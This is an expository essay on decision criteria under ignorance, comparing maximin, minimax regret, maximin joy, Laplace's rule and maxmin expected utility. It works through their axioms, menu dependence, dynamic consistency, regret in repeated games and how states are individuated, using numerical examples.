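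The same issue arises when a designer compares groups of people instead of states. Han (2026) objects that worst-case loss and worst-case regret both assume that a unit of loss means the same for every group. In a credit-scoring example, predictions could improve by at most 100 points for borrowers with long credit histories and 20 points for those with short ones. A model that falls 10 points short of the best for each group achieves 90 per cent of the possible improvement for the first group but only 50 per cent for the second. Han therefore measures each group's improvement as a share of what was possible. Whether this is fairer depends on what the points measure. If each point is a fixed amount of harm to a borrower, the 10-point shortfall harms borrowers in both groups equally, but Han's measure gives more weight to the second group's loss.

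### When good and bad states have no payoffs in common

Even a common scale may not be enough to single out a criterion. Suppose acts can yield only 0 or 1 in the recession and only 10, 20 or 25 in the boom. Maximin selects (1, 10) over (0, 20), and would do so whatever the two acts paid in the boom, because every boom payoff is higher than every recession payoff. A rule that compares acts only in the good states, here the boom, and selects the one with the highest minimum there would select (0, 20). Puppe and Schlag show that this rule satisfies all the axioms from which Milnor derived maximin.

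This is because only one of those axioms, symmetry, requires comparing outcomes in different states. Under symmetry, relabelling the states must not change how the agent ranks the acts. If payoffs of 10 and 25 were possible in both states, symmetry would make the acts (10, 25) and (25, 10) equally good, and a rule based only on the boom payoff would violate it by preferring (10, 25). But if no act can yield 25 in a recession, then (25, 10) is not a possible act, and the axiom does not apply.

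Minimax regret does not avoid this problem, even though regret is a difference within a state and the boom does affect the choice in the example. Puppe and Schlag find that the axioms for minimax regret also allow an agent to ignore either the good states or the bad ones when the payoffs do not overlap, and that the same is true of maximin joy. Knowing that the second act loses 10 in the boom and the first loses 1 in the recession does not tell an agent how the two losses compare.

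They restore uniqueness by requiring that the best possible payoff in any state be strictly higher than the worst possible payoff in any other. This makes each of the three criteria once more the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, with some adjustments to Milnor's originals. It is not enough for the payoff ranges to touch. For example, if a recession can yield only 0 or 1 and a boom only 1 or 20, the axioms permit either ranking of (0, 20) and (1, 1).

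Many decisions meet the condition. An outside option with the same value in every state makes payoffs overlap, and so does insurance. Puppe and Schlag describe a firm that sets a price from 0 to 4 without knowing its rival's price. Each unit costs the firm 1 to make, and there is a single customer who will pay up to 4. Whatever the rival does, the firm can lose money by charging 0 and avoid a loss by charging more, so the payoffs overlap. Minimax regret selects a price of 3, which limits regret to at most 0.5. Maximin and maximin joy rank the prices 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally.

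The boom-only rule is poor advice because it would ignore any loss in a recession. But in the example, maximin ignores the boom just as completely, and the axioms give no reason to prefer ignoring one state to ignoring the other. A defender of maximin could reply that the firm can imagine earning a boom profit in a recession, even if no act would produce it. Including such imaginary acts in the ranking would create the overlap. The argument for maximin would then rest partly on the firm's preferences between acts it could never choose.

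### States as persons

Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, connects these questions to ranking policies for a group of people. He treats each state as a person and each act as a policy, so an act's payoff in a state becomes that person's utility from the policy. The manufacturer's table then describes one person who gets 4 from A and 0 from B, and another who gets 1 from A and 3 from B. Maximin becomes the rule of favouring whoever is worst off, and Laplace's rule, which treats all states as equally probable, becomes the utilitarian rule of choosing the policy with the highest total utility.

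The available rules depend on how utilities can be compared. If we can say which of two outcomes is better but not by how much, the ranking of acts must stay the same when we apply one increasing function to every utility. Maskin adds that the ranking should be complete and independent of the menu, place dominated acts below the acts that dominate them, treat all states alike, and ignore states in which every act does equally well. He uses a theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers from social choice to show that only two rules meet all these conditions. *Lexicographic maximin* compares the lowest payoffs of two acts, then the next lowest if those are equal, and so on. *Lexicographic maximax* starts with the highest payoffs and works down. An agent who accepts the conditions but does not always choose by the best possible outcome therefore has to use lexicographic maximin.

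This result also needs enough possible outcomes. If there are only three levels, bad, middling and good, Maskin finds another rule that satisfies the same conditions. It agrees with lexicographic maximin except that it prefers one bad and two good results to three middling ones. As with the recession and the boom, when the range of outcomes is smaller, the conditions restrict fewer comparisons, so more rules satisfy them.

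Maskin dropped the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for this part of his argument because he found it a little odd to base a theory without probabilities on preferences among lotteries. Such a theory is consistent, though, since an agent may know the odds of a die roll but not those of a recession. If we keep the axioms and use one utility scale for all the states, differences in utility become meaningful and the conclusion changes. Maskin replaces the requirement that only order matters with a continuity condition, keeps the other conditions, and obtains Laplace's rule.

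He also restates Milnor's derivation of Laplace's rule, which uses *column linearity*, the condition that adding a constant to every payoff in one state should not affect the choice. Laplace's rule is the only one that satisfies this condition together with symmetry, strict dominance and a ranking that does not depend on the menu. The manufacturer's case shows why. Subtracting 1 from both payoffs in the flat state turns A into (4, 0) and B into (0, 2). If we add a third act C = (1, 3), subtracting 1 from the payoffs of A and C in the growth state turns them into (3, 0) and (0, 3), which symmetry ranks equally. C is better than B in both states, so A must be better than B as well. Minimax regret also satisfies column linearity, but the argument does not apply to it, because adding a third act can change how it ranks the first two.

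### How far a common scale reaches

Comparing utilities across states differs from comparing them across persons because the manufacturer is the same man whether or not demand grows. If he cares only about profit, and a given profit is worth as much to him in either state, his utility has the same zero and unit in both states. He then can't triple the payoffs in the flat state alone, so the altered tables describe different decisions rather than the same decision on a new scale. This reply works for maximin and minimax regret, but not for the ratio criterion, which changes its choice when we add 2 to every payoff in every state. It also doesn't restore uniqueness where good and bad states have no payoffs in common, because Puppe and Schlag already assume that the agent has a single preference over all outcomes.

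The reply also requires the agent's tastes to be the same in every state, which its choices among acts cannot establish. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider an agent that ranks its actions for every set of states it might think possible. They prove that if maximin reproduces these rankings with some table of payoffs, then minimax regret and the competitive ratio can each reproduce them with another table, and the converse also holds. For example, maximin selects B from A = (9, 1) and B = (5, 3). If we raise the best payoff in each state to 10, the acts become (10, 1) and (5, 10), and minimax regret also selects B. The two criteria also agree if the manufacturer knows the state. With only two acts, the new table just changes the zero and unit of utility in each state. With three or more, raising only the best payoffs can also change the relative sizes of the payoff differences within a state,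 and the agent's choices among lotteries within that state would reveal this.

An agent whose tastes depend on the state can still obtain a common scale by making the state part of the outcome. The man choosing insurance could ask himself whether he would prefer an even chance of being ill with £50,000 or healthy with £10,000 to being healthy with £5,000 for certain. His preferences among enough such lotteries would fix a single zero and unit of utility for both sickness and health. Some of these lotteries resemble choices that people make, such as whether to take a dangerous job that offers money along with a known chance of injury. But nobody offers a firm a lottery with known odds of a recession, so its managers would have to judge what they would choose if someone did.

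## Which options regret compares with

The manufacturer has so far chosen between enlarging his factory (A) and leaving it alone (B). Suppose he could also rent out most of the building on a long lease (C). The payoff from C is 8 if demand stays flat and −5 if demand grows, because he would then have no room to fill his orders.

| Act | Demand grows | Demand stays flat | Highest regret without C | Highest regret with C |
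|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | −5 | 8 | – | 9 |

Without C, minimax regret selects A. Adding C raises the best available payoff under flat demand from 3 to 8, which adds 5 to the regret of both A and B in that state. A's highest regret becomes 7 and B's becomes 5, so minimax regret now selects B. The manufacturer switches from A to B because the lease is available, even though he does not take it and it does not change what A or B would earn him. Maximin selects A in both cases, because C's lowest payoff is lower than A's.

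The effect depends on C's payoff under flat demand. He stays with A if that payoff is below 5, takes B if it is between 5 and 12, and takes C only if it is above 12.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the condition that adding an act to the menu does not change how the other acts are ranked. Maximin satisfies it because an act's lowest payoff does not depend on what else is available. Expected utility, Laplace's rule and the Hurwicz criterion also satisfy it. Minimax regret violates it because it compares an act's payoff in each state with the best payoff on the menu in that state, which a new act can raise.

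Using a set of priors does not remove regret's dependence on the menu. In *Choice Structures in Games*, Galeazzi and Marti (2023) give the example of a player with four actions, whose payoffs when her opponent plays left or right are u = (5, 0), m = (3, 0), c = (1, 3) and d = (1, 2). She believes that the probability of right is at least 0.25. The highest expected regret is 3 for u, m and c and 3.25 for d, so she is indifferent among the first three. If u becomes unavailable, the figures are 3 for m, 1.5 for c and 1.75 for d, so she chooses c. No single ranking describes both choices, because it would have to place m level with c and also below it. Describing her choices requires a *choice function*, which lists what she would choose from each possible menu. An agent who follows maxmin expected utility uses the same ranking for every menu.

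The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection to minimax regret in 1954. He imagined a criterion that selects d3 from four strategies but switches to d2 when d4 becomes unavailable. He wrote that the presence of an undesirable d4 "should not have an influence on the choice among the remaining strategies". Manski quotes the passage in *Econometrics For Decision Making* and observes that it is Chernoff's whole argument. Chernoff relied on his own sense of what is reasonable and did not explain why a criterion should meet this condition. Some later theorists, including the economist Ken Binmore, have agreed with Chernoff, but Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that nobody can judge a criterion by such axioms without considering the context of the decision.

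Manski replies that a violation matters only if it lowers welfare. If minimax regret selects a single act, no other act on the menu dominates it, and if it selects several, at least one of them is normally undominated. B is undominated, since neither A nor C is at least as good as B in both states. Manski also argues that an agent needs a reasonable choice from the menu he faces, and need not care whether it is consistent with what he would have chosen from other menus. On this view, any rule that respects dominance is rational, and expected utility has no special status.

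This reply rebuts the charge that minimax regret leads to plainly bad choices, but it sets a low standard. Maximin, Laplace's rule and even the rule of choosing by the highest payoff also meet that standard after breaking ties by dominance. The reply also doesn't cover acts outside the menu. In the earlier table with four acts, minimax regret selected a4 from the pure acts, although a coin toss between a1 and a3 dominated a4.

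The appeal to the actual menu also requires there to be a fact about which options are on it. A manufacturer could rent out his building, sell it, borrow against it or bet on the price of his own goods, and some of these would pay extremely well in one state and ruin him in the other. Under maximin he can leave the ruinous options off his list, because adding an option he would reject cannot change his choice, but minimax regret requires him to decide which of them count as available before he can choose between A and B.

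C's presence might be a good reason to prefer B if it carried information. For instance, a tenant who offers a generous lease may have noticed that trade is slack. But this would be a reason to reconsider how likely flat demand is, and a manufacturer who follows minimax regret switches to B even if he knows that the tenant picked the building at random.

A better defence of the change is that regret measures how much ignorance harms the manufacturer. If he knew that demand would stay flat, he could earn 8 with C on the menu and only 3 without it, so he loses more by not knowing when C is available. B limits this loss to 5 and A does not. Anyone who thinks that he should keep the loss small has to accept that it depends on what he could do with the knowledge. Someone who sees no reason to choose by that loss will think Chernoff's example shows an act being rejected because of a payoff that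 the manufacturer was never going to get. Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore adds little to the dispute about benchmarks when a single agent chooses from a fixed menu.

Regret's dependence on the available options matters more when other people can add options. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that any act that is uniquely best in some state can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable option. The added option beats that act by a wide margin in that state and is far worse than the rest in every other state. The act's largest regret is then this margin. Every other original option has a larger regret in the same state, and the added option has a larger regret in the other states.

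Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which reinforcements of the electricity network to start. Anderson and Zachary construct a simple case with three proposed projects and three scenarios. Project X saves (1, 1, −1) across the scenarios, Y saves (−1, 2, 2) and Z saves (0, −3, 2), and the savings from different projects add up. If firms propose only X and Y, the planner builds both, with a highest regret of 1. If a firm also proposes Z, the planner builds Y alone, with a highest regret of 2, so X's developer loses the contract even though Z is not built. This happens because Y and Z together would save 4 in the third scenario, the only one where X loses money. The best possible saving in that scenario therefore rises from 2 to 4, which raises the highest regret of building X and Y from 1 to 3.

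A planner who wants to prevent such manipulation could measure results against the median payoff in each scenario, which one extreme option can hardly change. However, a rule that ranks acts by their regrets can avoid menu dependence entirely only by acting as if the states had probabilities, which regret is meant to do without. Anderson and Zachary prove that if such a rule is continuous, never favours higher regrets, applies to at least three options and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Changing a third option can raise the regrets of the other two by the same amount in any one state. If this must never affect how those two compare, only the differences between their payoffs can matter, and the rule has to add up these differences using a fixed weight for each state, which acts as that state's probability.

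### Acts that are never best and acts that are never worst

Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker condition. Adding an act cannot change how the others compare if, in every state, some act already on the menu does at least as well. The best payoff in each state then stays the same, so the regrets of the existing acts do too. For example, adding (3, 2) to A and B leaves their highest regrets at 2 and 4. The manufacturer takes the new act, whose highest regret is 1, but still ranks A above B.

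Dominated acts always meet this condition. In Gulko and Leung's example, someone deciding between one $10 lottery ticket and two $5 tickets can ignore the option of burning the money. Chernoff's complaint therefore does not apply to minimax regret if "undesirable" means that another option is at least as good in every state. The lease is not undesirable in this sense, because the manufacturer would prefer it to every other option if he knew that demand would stay flat. It is irrelevant only in the sense that he rejects it.

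Maximin joy, which measures an act by its smallest margin over the worst available payoff, has the opposite immunity. Adding a new act does not change the joy of the others if, in every state, some existing act does at least as badly. An agent who follows this rule can therefore ignore an excellent new option that he cannot take, provided it is not the worst in any state, but a poor one can change his choice. Gulko and Leung illustrate this with a buyer who will go either on safari or to the World Cup and does not know which.

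| Camera | Safari | World Cup | Smallest joy without the decoy | Smallest joy with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Sports | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Obsolete travel model | 3 | 3 | – | 0 |

Under maximin joy, the travel and sports cameras tie when they are the only two on the shelf, because each is the worst available in one state. If the seller adds an obsolete travel camera, the good travel camera is no longer the worst in any state, so maximin joy selects it. Under minimax regret, the two good cameras each have a highest regret of 2, with or without the obsolete one.

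Adding a dominated act can also reverse a strict preference. Maximin joy selects the second of the acts (9, 2, 6), (5, 3, 7) and (4, 8, 8), because its smallest joy is 1 and the others' is 0. Adding (1, 5, 6), which the third act dominates, lowers the worst payoff in the first state from 4 to 1. This raises the third act's smallest joy to 2, so maximin joy now selects the third act.

Psychologists call such shifts the *decoy effect*. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung cite, 106 people chose between $6 in cash and a Cross pen, and 36 per cent took the pen. Of another 115 people who could also choose an unattractive pen, 46 per cent took the Cross pen and 2 per cent took the unattractive one. The rise of 10 percentage points is only about one and a half standard errors, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself. But Gulko and Leung also cite decoy effects in choices of restaurants, health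 plans and political candidates, and in honeybees and grey jays.

Maximin joy fits the direction of these results, unlike maximin and minimax regret, whose recommendations don't change when a dominated option is added. It fits the numbers less well. The rule treats the cash and the pen as equally good when they are the only options, but almost two thirds of the first group preferred the cash. When the decoy is present, the rule recommends the Cross pen to everyone, but fewer than half of the second group took it. It is also unclear what the states are when someone chooses between a pen and six dollars. The camera choice has states only because Gulko and Leung supplied a safari and a World Cup.

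Even a perfect fit to how people choose would not show that they should choose that way. The seller put the obsolete camera on the shelf to influence the buyer, and a buyer who understood this would be unlikely to adopt a rule that lets the camera change their choice.

### Options already given up

Decisions often come in sequence, and each one removes options from the menu. An agent whose criterion depends on the menu has to decide whether the lost options still count, and his choice can determine whether other people can exploit him. Consider three acts whose payoffs in three states are (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Taken in pairs, minimax regret ranks the first above the second, the second above the third and the third above the first, because the preferred act in each pair is better by 2 in one state and worse by only 1 in each of the others. Someone who compares only the act he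 holds with the one on offer would pay a small fee for each exchange, and after three exchanges he would have his original act and less money. If he always measures regret against all three acts, each has a maximum regret of 2, and he has no reason to pay for any exchange.

In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2016) study this question in general. They give the example of a student who has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be hard or easy. Their conditions hold if, for example, each day of play is worth 2 to her and, when the exam is hard, studying on both days is worth 5 and never studying loses her 3.

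| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Highest regret on day one | Highest regret on day two, ignoring the lost plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 5 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Play, then study | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Play on both days | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

On the first day she decides to play and then study, which has the lowest maximum regret. On the second day she can no longer study on both days. If she drops that plan from the comparison, the best payoff with a hard exam falls from 5 to 2. Playing again then has a maximum regret of 1 and studying has 2, so she plays again, although she has learned nothing about the exam. If she keeps the lost plan in the comparison, studying still has a maximum regret of 3 and playing again has 4, so she studies as planned. A maximin student would also play and then study, because her ranking does not depend on what she has given up.

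Halpern and Leung prove that the student's case is typical. If an agent learns nothing about the states and keeps every initial plan in the comparison, minimising regret never leads her to abandon a plan she could still carry out. Each plan is still compared with the same plans as before, so its regret doesn't change, and a plan that had the lowest maximum regret at the start still has the lowest among those that remain.

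They also show that an agent who always ignores lost options cannot avoid such reversals. Suppose an agent's first move leaves two options, (1, 2) and (2.1, 1). In one problem the move gives up (3, 0), and in another it gives up (0, 3). The best initial plan leads to (2.1, 1) in the first problem and to (1, 2) in the second. If she ignores the lost option, the two problems look the same after the first move, so she takes (2.1, 1) in both and abandons her plan in the second.

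Keeping lost options in the comparison is not enough to make an agent stick to her plan if she learns something along the way. Suppose the student knows that 60 per cent of exams are short. Playing on the second day leaves her 7 worse off than studying if the exam is long, and studying leaves her 5 worse off than playing if it is short. The expected regret of playing is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 and that of studying is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so she plans to play. Before the second day she will learn which of two examiners set the exam. Each sets half of the exams, but she doesn't know how the short ones divide between them, so anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent of either examiner's exams could be short. Whichever name she hears, the highest expected regret is now 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 for playing and 1 × 5 = 5 for studying, so she will abandon her plan and study.

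To rule this out, Halpern and Leung require a form of *rectangularity*, a condition that Epstein and Schneider introduced for maxmin expected utility. Roughly, if the agent allows a range of probabilities for what she may learn, and another for what follows each piece of news, she must also allow every combination of them. Halpern and Leung extend the condition to agents who give some priors more weight than others. If regret is also measured against a fixed set of options, the regret of a plan can be computed from its regrets after each piece of news, so a plan that is best beforehand remains best afterwards.

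The student's priors are not rectangular, because she excludes the case where both examiners set short exams only 20 per cent of the time. If she includes it, the highest expected regrets are 5.6 and 5 from the start, and she plans to study. Her choices are then consistent, but she has had to disregard her knowledge that 60 per cent of exams are short. An agent who follows maxmin expected utility can also have to disregard such knowledge to be consistent, but the need to keep lost options in the comparison is peculiar to regret.

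Many decision theorists hold that an agent should ignore forgone options because they can no longer happen. It also seems odd to choose a job at fifty by comparing it with a career one could have started at twenty. Halpern and Leung note that people do make such comparisons, and they leave open whether an agent should. Alternatively, the student could foresee that she will not study on the second day. She would then treat "play, then study" as a plan she cannot carry out, and choose between studying on both days and never studying, each of which has a maximum regret of 4. This makes her behaviour predictable, but she gives up the plan she considers best.

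The need to keep lost options in the comparison is hard to reconcile with Manski's reply to Chernoff. If only the menu an agent faces matters, the student has two plans to choose from on the second day, and playing minimizes her maximum regret. To stick to her original plan, she has to compare her options with one that is no longer available. The two positions are compatible only if she makes a single choice at the start and can bind herself to it. Manski's statistical work, which follows Wald, meets this condition because the planner commits to a rule for using the data before seeing them.

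### The comparison in repeated decisions

In *online learning*, a branch of computer science, an algorithm makes the same kind of choice many times and observes the results as it goes. Its designers usually judge it by its regret over the whole sequence, but they rarely compare it with someone who knew the state in every round, since that standard is normally out of reach. The usual measure, *external regret*, compares the algorithm with the single action that would have earned most if repeated throughout:

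external regret = max over actions a of Σ u(a, o_t) − Σ u(a_t, o_t),

where a_t is the algorithm's action in round t and o_t is what its opponent or environment did in that round. If the manufacturer faced his choice 100 times, with growing and flat demand in turn, perfect foresight would earn him 350. Repeating A would earn 250 and repeating B 150, so external regret measures his result against 250.

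An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out that the strength of this guarantee depends on what the algorithm is compared with. An algorithm with no external regret does about as well as the best fixed action, but even that action may do poorly.

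The comparison makes sense if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the algorithm did. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that it loses its meaning when the opponent reacts. External regret then compares the algorithm's result with that of a player who takes different actions while the opponent keeps responding to the algorithm's actions, which could never happen. An algorithm could even achieve low regret by repeating an action that provokes the opponent into making every option as bad as possible in the next round. Its results would be terrible, but no fixed action would look better against the same moves.

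Arora and colleagues instead propose *policy regret*, which compares the algorithm's result with what another sequence of actions would have earned if the opponent had responded to that sequence. In their main results, each alternative again repeats a single action.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. In each round, each of two players cooperates or defects. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays *tit-for-tat*: he cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

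A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 104 over 100 rounds. The opponent cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Against those moves, always cooperating would have earned 3, so the player has no external regret. A player who always cooperates earns 300, because the opponent cooperates in every round. Always defecting against those same moves would have earned 500, so this player's external regret is 200.

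| Player's strategy | Payoff over 100 rounds | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Policy regret favors the cooperator instead. If the defector had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and she would have earned 300 instead of 104. The cooperator would have earned only 104 by always defecting. Her external regret compares her payoff with 500, which no strategy can earn against tit-for-tat.

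No player can keep both external regret and policy regret low against tit-for-tat over a long game. Defecting earns 2 more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates and 1 more if he defects, so every round of cooperation adds at least 1 to external regret. To keep external regret per round near zero, the player must defect in almost every round. Tit-for-tat then does the same, and the player earns about 1 a round. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) shows that the two measures conflict in some settings, but that a wide class of algorithms can keep both low if the opponent also uses an algorithm from that class. Tit-for-tat is not in this class, because it keeps cooperating with a cooperator and so accumulates external regret.

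External regret goes wrong here because it treats the opponent's moves as the state. In the terms used for one-off decisions, a state must not depend on the agent's act, but these moves do. Suppose we take the opponent's strategy as the state instead. In the state where he plays tit-for-tat, "always defect" scores 104 and "always cooperate" scores 300, and ordinary regret is the same as policy regret.

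Policy regret is the better measure of how well a player has done against a reactive opponent, but low policy regret is much harder to guarantee. Arora and colleagues prove that, for every algorithm, some opponent makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The algorithm must choose some action in the first round with positive probability p. The opponent imposes a loss of 1 in every later round if the algorithm began with this action, and no loss otherwise. Over T rounds, the expected loss is about p × T, while a player who repeated any other action would lose nothing. External regret is zero throughout, because from the second round on all actions do equally well. The algorithm cannot avoid the loss by learning, because it can discover the opponent's rule only after its first choice has fixed all later losses.

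The situation improves if the opponent's memory is limited, so that his response depends only on the last few rounds, or on just one in the case of tit-for-tat. An algorithm can then repeat each action for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory and treat the block's average result as a single observation. The start of each block still reflects the previous action, but the rest shows how the opponent responds to the current one. Arora and colleagues show that this turns a guarantee of external regret proportional to the square root of T into a guarantee of policy regret proportional to T to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, the totals over a million rounds are 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, and either way the regret per round tends to zero.

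Even policy regret depends on which alternatives count. Someone who cooperates against tit-for-tat for 99 rounds and defects in the last earns 302, so if this strategy is included, a player who always cooperates has a policy regret of 2. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) includes such alternatives by comparing a player with strategies that may change over time and respond to the history of play. By this measure, two players who both use tit-for-tat have low regret. They earn an average of 0.6 each on the paper's payoff scale, whereas two players who minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2. Low regret is also harder to guarantee when more strategies are compared. Liu and colleagues show that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds if strategies may react in arbitrarily different ways to different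 histories, so they require players to behave similarly after similar histories.

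## Dividing the states, admitting probabilities and setting the degree of pessimism

Every criterion needs a list of states as well as a menu of acts, and there is usually more than one way to draw up the list. So far the manufacturer has distinguished two states, growing demand and flat demand. Enlarging his factory (A) pays 4 if demand grows and 1 if it stays flat, while leaving it alone (B) pays 0 and 3. But demand could stay flat because of a recession, a new competitor or a change in fashion. He could count these as three states even if the cause makes no difference to his profits.

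He could also break down a single payoff. Suppose the 4 for A stands for an even chance of 9 or −1, because the new machinery may run well or badly at full capacity and the maker's records show that half of these machines run well. Or the 3 for B might stand for an even chance of 11 or −5, because in a flat market he would spend his spare cash bidding for a government contract that he wins half the time. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, these gambles are worth exactly 4 and 3 to him. He can keep each gamble as a single payoff or treat its results as separate states.

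| States he distinguishes | A | B | Laplace's rule | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, flat | (4, 1) | (0, 3) | A | A | A |
| Growth, three kinds of flat | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 3, 3, 3) | B | A | A |
| Growth with good or bad machinery, flat | (9, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 3) | A | B | A |
| Growth, flat with the contract won or lost | (4, 1, 1) | (0, 11, −5) | tie | A | B |

In the second row, Laplace's rule selects B because it now assigns flat demand a probability of three quarters. Maximin and minimax regret still select A, since repeating a column adds no new payoffs or regrets. In the third row, A's lowest payoff is −1 and B's is 0, so maximin selects B. In the fourth row, A's largest regret is 10, for the contract he would have won, and B's is 6, so minimax regret selects B. Redescribing the same decision can therefore reverse each criterion's choice.

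### Whether any rule can ignore the division

Ken Binmore considers sensitivity to duplicate states sufficient reason to reject Laplace's rule. He argues that someone who is completely ignorant about the states has no reason to treat two copies of a state as different but equally probable. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that this objection would rule out every plausible rule, because they all have the same fault.

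His proof uses three acts, x = (2, 1, 1), y = (1, 2, 2) and z = (2, 2, 1). It starts with only two states, in which x pays (2, 1) and y pays (1, 2). Swapping the states turns x into y, so an agent who has no reason to think either state more probable should be indifferent between them. Splitting the second state in two gives the three-state versions of x and y, and if splitting a state doesn't affect preferences, the agent is still indifferent. Swapping the first and third states turns y into z, so the agent should also be indifferent between y and z. If indifference is transitive, x and z are then equally good, even though z pays as much as x in the first and third states and more in the second.

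So no rule can satisfy all the proof's conditions: symmetry between states, indifference to duplicate states, transitivity, dominance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The proof needs the last condition because it first compares the acts in pairs and then puts all three on one menu. Gustafsson lists the conditions each rule violates. Laplace's rule and lexicographic maximin, which compares the next-lowest payoffs when the lowest are equal, violate indifference to duplicate states. Maximin and the Hurwicz criterion violate dominance, since they rank x and z equally. Minimax regret violates dominance and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

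A defender of maximin can avoid the theorem's conclusion by using dominance to break ties. From a menu of x, y and z, he would then choose y or z. His ranking is no longer transitive, because x ties with y and y ties with z although z is better than x, but he never chooses a dominated act and duplicate states never affect his choice. Someone who agrees with Manski that only the choice from the actual menu matters could accept this. Unless a rule must supply a transitive ranking, therefore, the theorem doesn't show that all rules are sensitive to duplicate states. It also doesn't cover the division of a state into new states with different payoffs, which affected maximin and minimax regret in the manufacturer's case.

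The trouble would disappear if there were one correct list of states. Gustafsson considers counting two states as distinct if and only if some possible act has different outcomes in them. He says "possible" rather than "available" because a list that depended on which acts were available would violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. He admits that this would probably make the number of states very large. The manufacturer could bet on whether a recession or a change in fashion had kept demand flat, so those would be separate states, as would any further details someone could bet on.

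*A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason* (Sinn, 1980) defends Laplace's rule differently. It argues that an agent who sees no reason to prefer one division of the states to another should treat the divisions as equally probable. Sinn's example, taken from Savage, is an urn that holds two white balls, two black balls or one of each, from which someone draws both balls. Counting three cases gives a probability of 1/3 for one of each. Counting the order in which the balls are drawn gives four cases and a probability of 1/2. Sinn averages the two probabilities and gets 5/12.

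Averaging over divisions gives an answer only once the agent has a list of them. For the manufacturer, growth has a probability of 1/2 with two states and 1/4 with four. The average, 3/8, is above the threshold of 1/3 at which A becomes better than B. If he thinks of a third division, with five kinds of flat demand, growth has a probability of 1/6 there, the average falls to 11/36, and he switches to B. Sinn might accept this, since he wants subjective probabilities and holds that a person who sees no difference between three cases should give each a probability of 1/3, even if a better analysis would show otherwise. But then the choice between A and B depends on how many divisions the manufacturer thinks of.

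### Sets of priors

The natural response to the machinery example is that the manufacturer knows the odds for the machinery and lacks them only for demand. He can represent this with a set of priors by listing all three states in the third row of the table and admitting every probability distribution that makes good and bad machinery equally likely if demand grows. For each probability of growth, A's expected utility is then the same as in the two-state table. The lowest expected utility is 1 for A and 0 for B, so he chooses A however he describes the decision.

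Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed the corresponding rule, maxmin expected utility, in 1989. For a set of priors P, the agent chooses the act a that maximises

the minimum over all p in P of Σ p(s) × u(a, s).

If P contains every distribution, this is maximin, and if it contains only one, it is expected utility.

Minimax regret does not always benefit in the same way. In the contract example, suppose the manufacturer admits every distribution that makes winning and losing the contract equally likely if demand stays flat. A's highest expected ex-post regret is 5 and B's is 4, so he still switches to B. This measure now compares him with someone who knows in advance whether the bid will succeed and who gains from every extra detail in the list of states. Ex-ante regret is 2 for A and 4 for B, as in the original table, so he stays with A if he uses that measure.

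Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule by weakening one axiom of expected utility theory. *Independence* requires that an agent who prefers one act to another still prefers it after each is mixed with the same third act in a lottery with the same known odds. Their weaker version requires this only if the third act has the same payoff in every state. They also assume that when two acts are equally good, a lottery between them is at least as good as either. For example, an agent might be indifferent between the acts (1, 0) and (0, 1) but prefer a fair coin toss between them, because the toss has an expected payoff of 1/2 in both states.

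An agent whose preferences meet these conditions behaves as if he had a set of priors. Halpern and Leung (2018) note in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* that this set is unique if we require it to be closed and convex. But the theorem infers the priors from a complete set of preferences, so an agent who wants to use the rule to work out how to choose has to get his priors from somewhere else.

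The choice can depend on the exact limits of the set. If the probability of growth lies between l and h, maxmin expected utility selects A when l + h is above 2/3. Minimising the highest ex-post expected regret selects A when l + 2h is above 1. With the earlier range of 0.1 to 0.5, the first rule selected B and the second selected A. Raising the upper limit to 0.6 makes both select A, and lowering it to 0.4 makes both select B. The manufacturer would need a reason to set the limit at 0.5 rather than 0.4 or 0.6. Halpern and Leung similarly object that sets of priors in general put a sharp boundary between distributions that count fully and those that do not count at all.

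### Treating part of the uncertainty as hostile

A pair of bets shows why it matters where this boundary is drawn. Someone has tossed a coin that may be weighted, and the agent can say only that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and returns $1.10 if the coin came up heads. The other costs the same and returns $1.10 if it came up tails. (The amounts are small enough to treat money as utility.) Under maxmin expected utility, the agent values each bet at its worst probability, 0.4, where it loses 6 cents on average, and so rejects either bet offered alone. It accepts the two together, because they cost $1 and are certain to return $1.10. An agent with any single probability for heads would accept at least one bet by itself, as would a maxmin agent whose interval ran from 0.46 to 0.54.

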